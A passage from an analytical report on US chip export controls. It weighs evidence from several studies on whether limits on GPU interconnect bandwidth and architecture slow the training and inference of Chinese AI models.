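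Peak arithmetic is a poor predictor of speed on this kind of work, so a rule based on it alone leaves a wide range of possible performance. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, explored chip designs that comply with the export rules and predicted how fast they would run language models. Adding limits on architectural features to the limit on peak arithmetic narrowed the range of predicted performance by up to 42.4 times.

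The 42.4 figure is the best case among their combinations, and it applies only to inference. They did not test whether the same features predict training speed. Their best compliant designs beat a restricted chip by 4% at processing prompts but by 27% at generating text. Prompt processing is the part of inference that resembles training, so adding architectural features to a training estimate may help much less.

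### Do bandwidth caps still matter?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie argue that adaptation makes hardware limits largely futile. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, an MoE model that Tencent trained on H20s and released in November 2024. They credit its success to techniques such as 16-bit arithmetic, splitting the model's stored data across many chips, and sending data directly between GPUs without going through the host processor.

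The example is weaker evidence about bandwidth than it looks, because the H20 is restricted in arithmetic speed. It shows that a company can train a competitive model on chips with slow arithmetic, but not how many more chips or days it needed. The techniques Gupta and colleagues list also speed up unrestricted chips. DeepSeek-V3 supports their conclusion much better, since its engineers used H800s and left little delay that a faster link could remove. A penalty of 10% or less, equivalent to less than a month of progress, is close to what Gupta and colleagues mean by "futile".

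They also suggest that the US government train models on constrained hardware to learn what foreign developers can achieve. Doing this on both H800s and H100s, with equal tuning, would measure the adapted penalty directly.

Epoch AI argues that bandwidth losses grow with scale. It estimates that data movement makes training inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and in 2024 it expected developers to reach that size in around three years. The largest run it has since recorded, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Fivefold annual growth from there would still reach the limit in late 2027. DeepSeek-V4 used far less compute, so at the same rate DeepSeek would not reach the limit until about 2031. Developers could delay the problem by training on fewer tokens per parameter, but Epoch AI points out that they would get less capability from the same compute.

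Epoch AI's argument is about bandwidth in general, and most of the slowdown it predicts would also affect H100s. In the earlier calculation, making the training run a hundred times larger raised the H800's penalty by only five percentage points. However, a cap on link bandwidth could do more harm in racks that join 72 chips.

Small penalties also become expensive across a large fleet. In a data centre with 1.5 million H100-class chips, a 10% penalty wastes the work of about 136,000 chips, worth $2.4 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. But the resulting delay is still 0.7 months, the same as for a cluster of 2,000 chips. A larger fleet also makes it easier to recoup the cost of adapting to the bandwidth limit.

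AI Frontiers makes the strongest case that bandwidth limits matter. It argues that advanced chips need fast memory and that a shortage of this memory will limit how many of these chips Huawei can build. Software can reduce memory traffic by storing weights in fewer bits or generating text for more users at once, but it can't increase the number of chips available.
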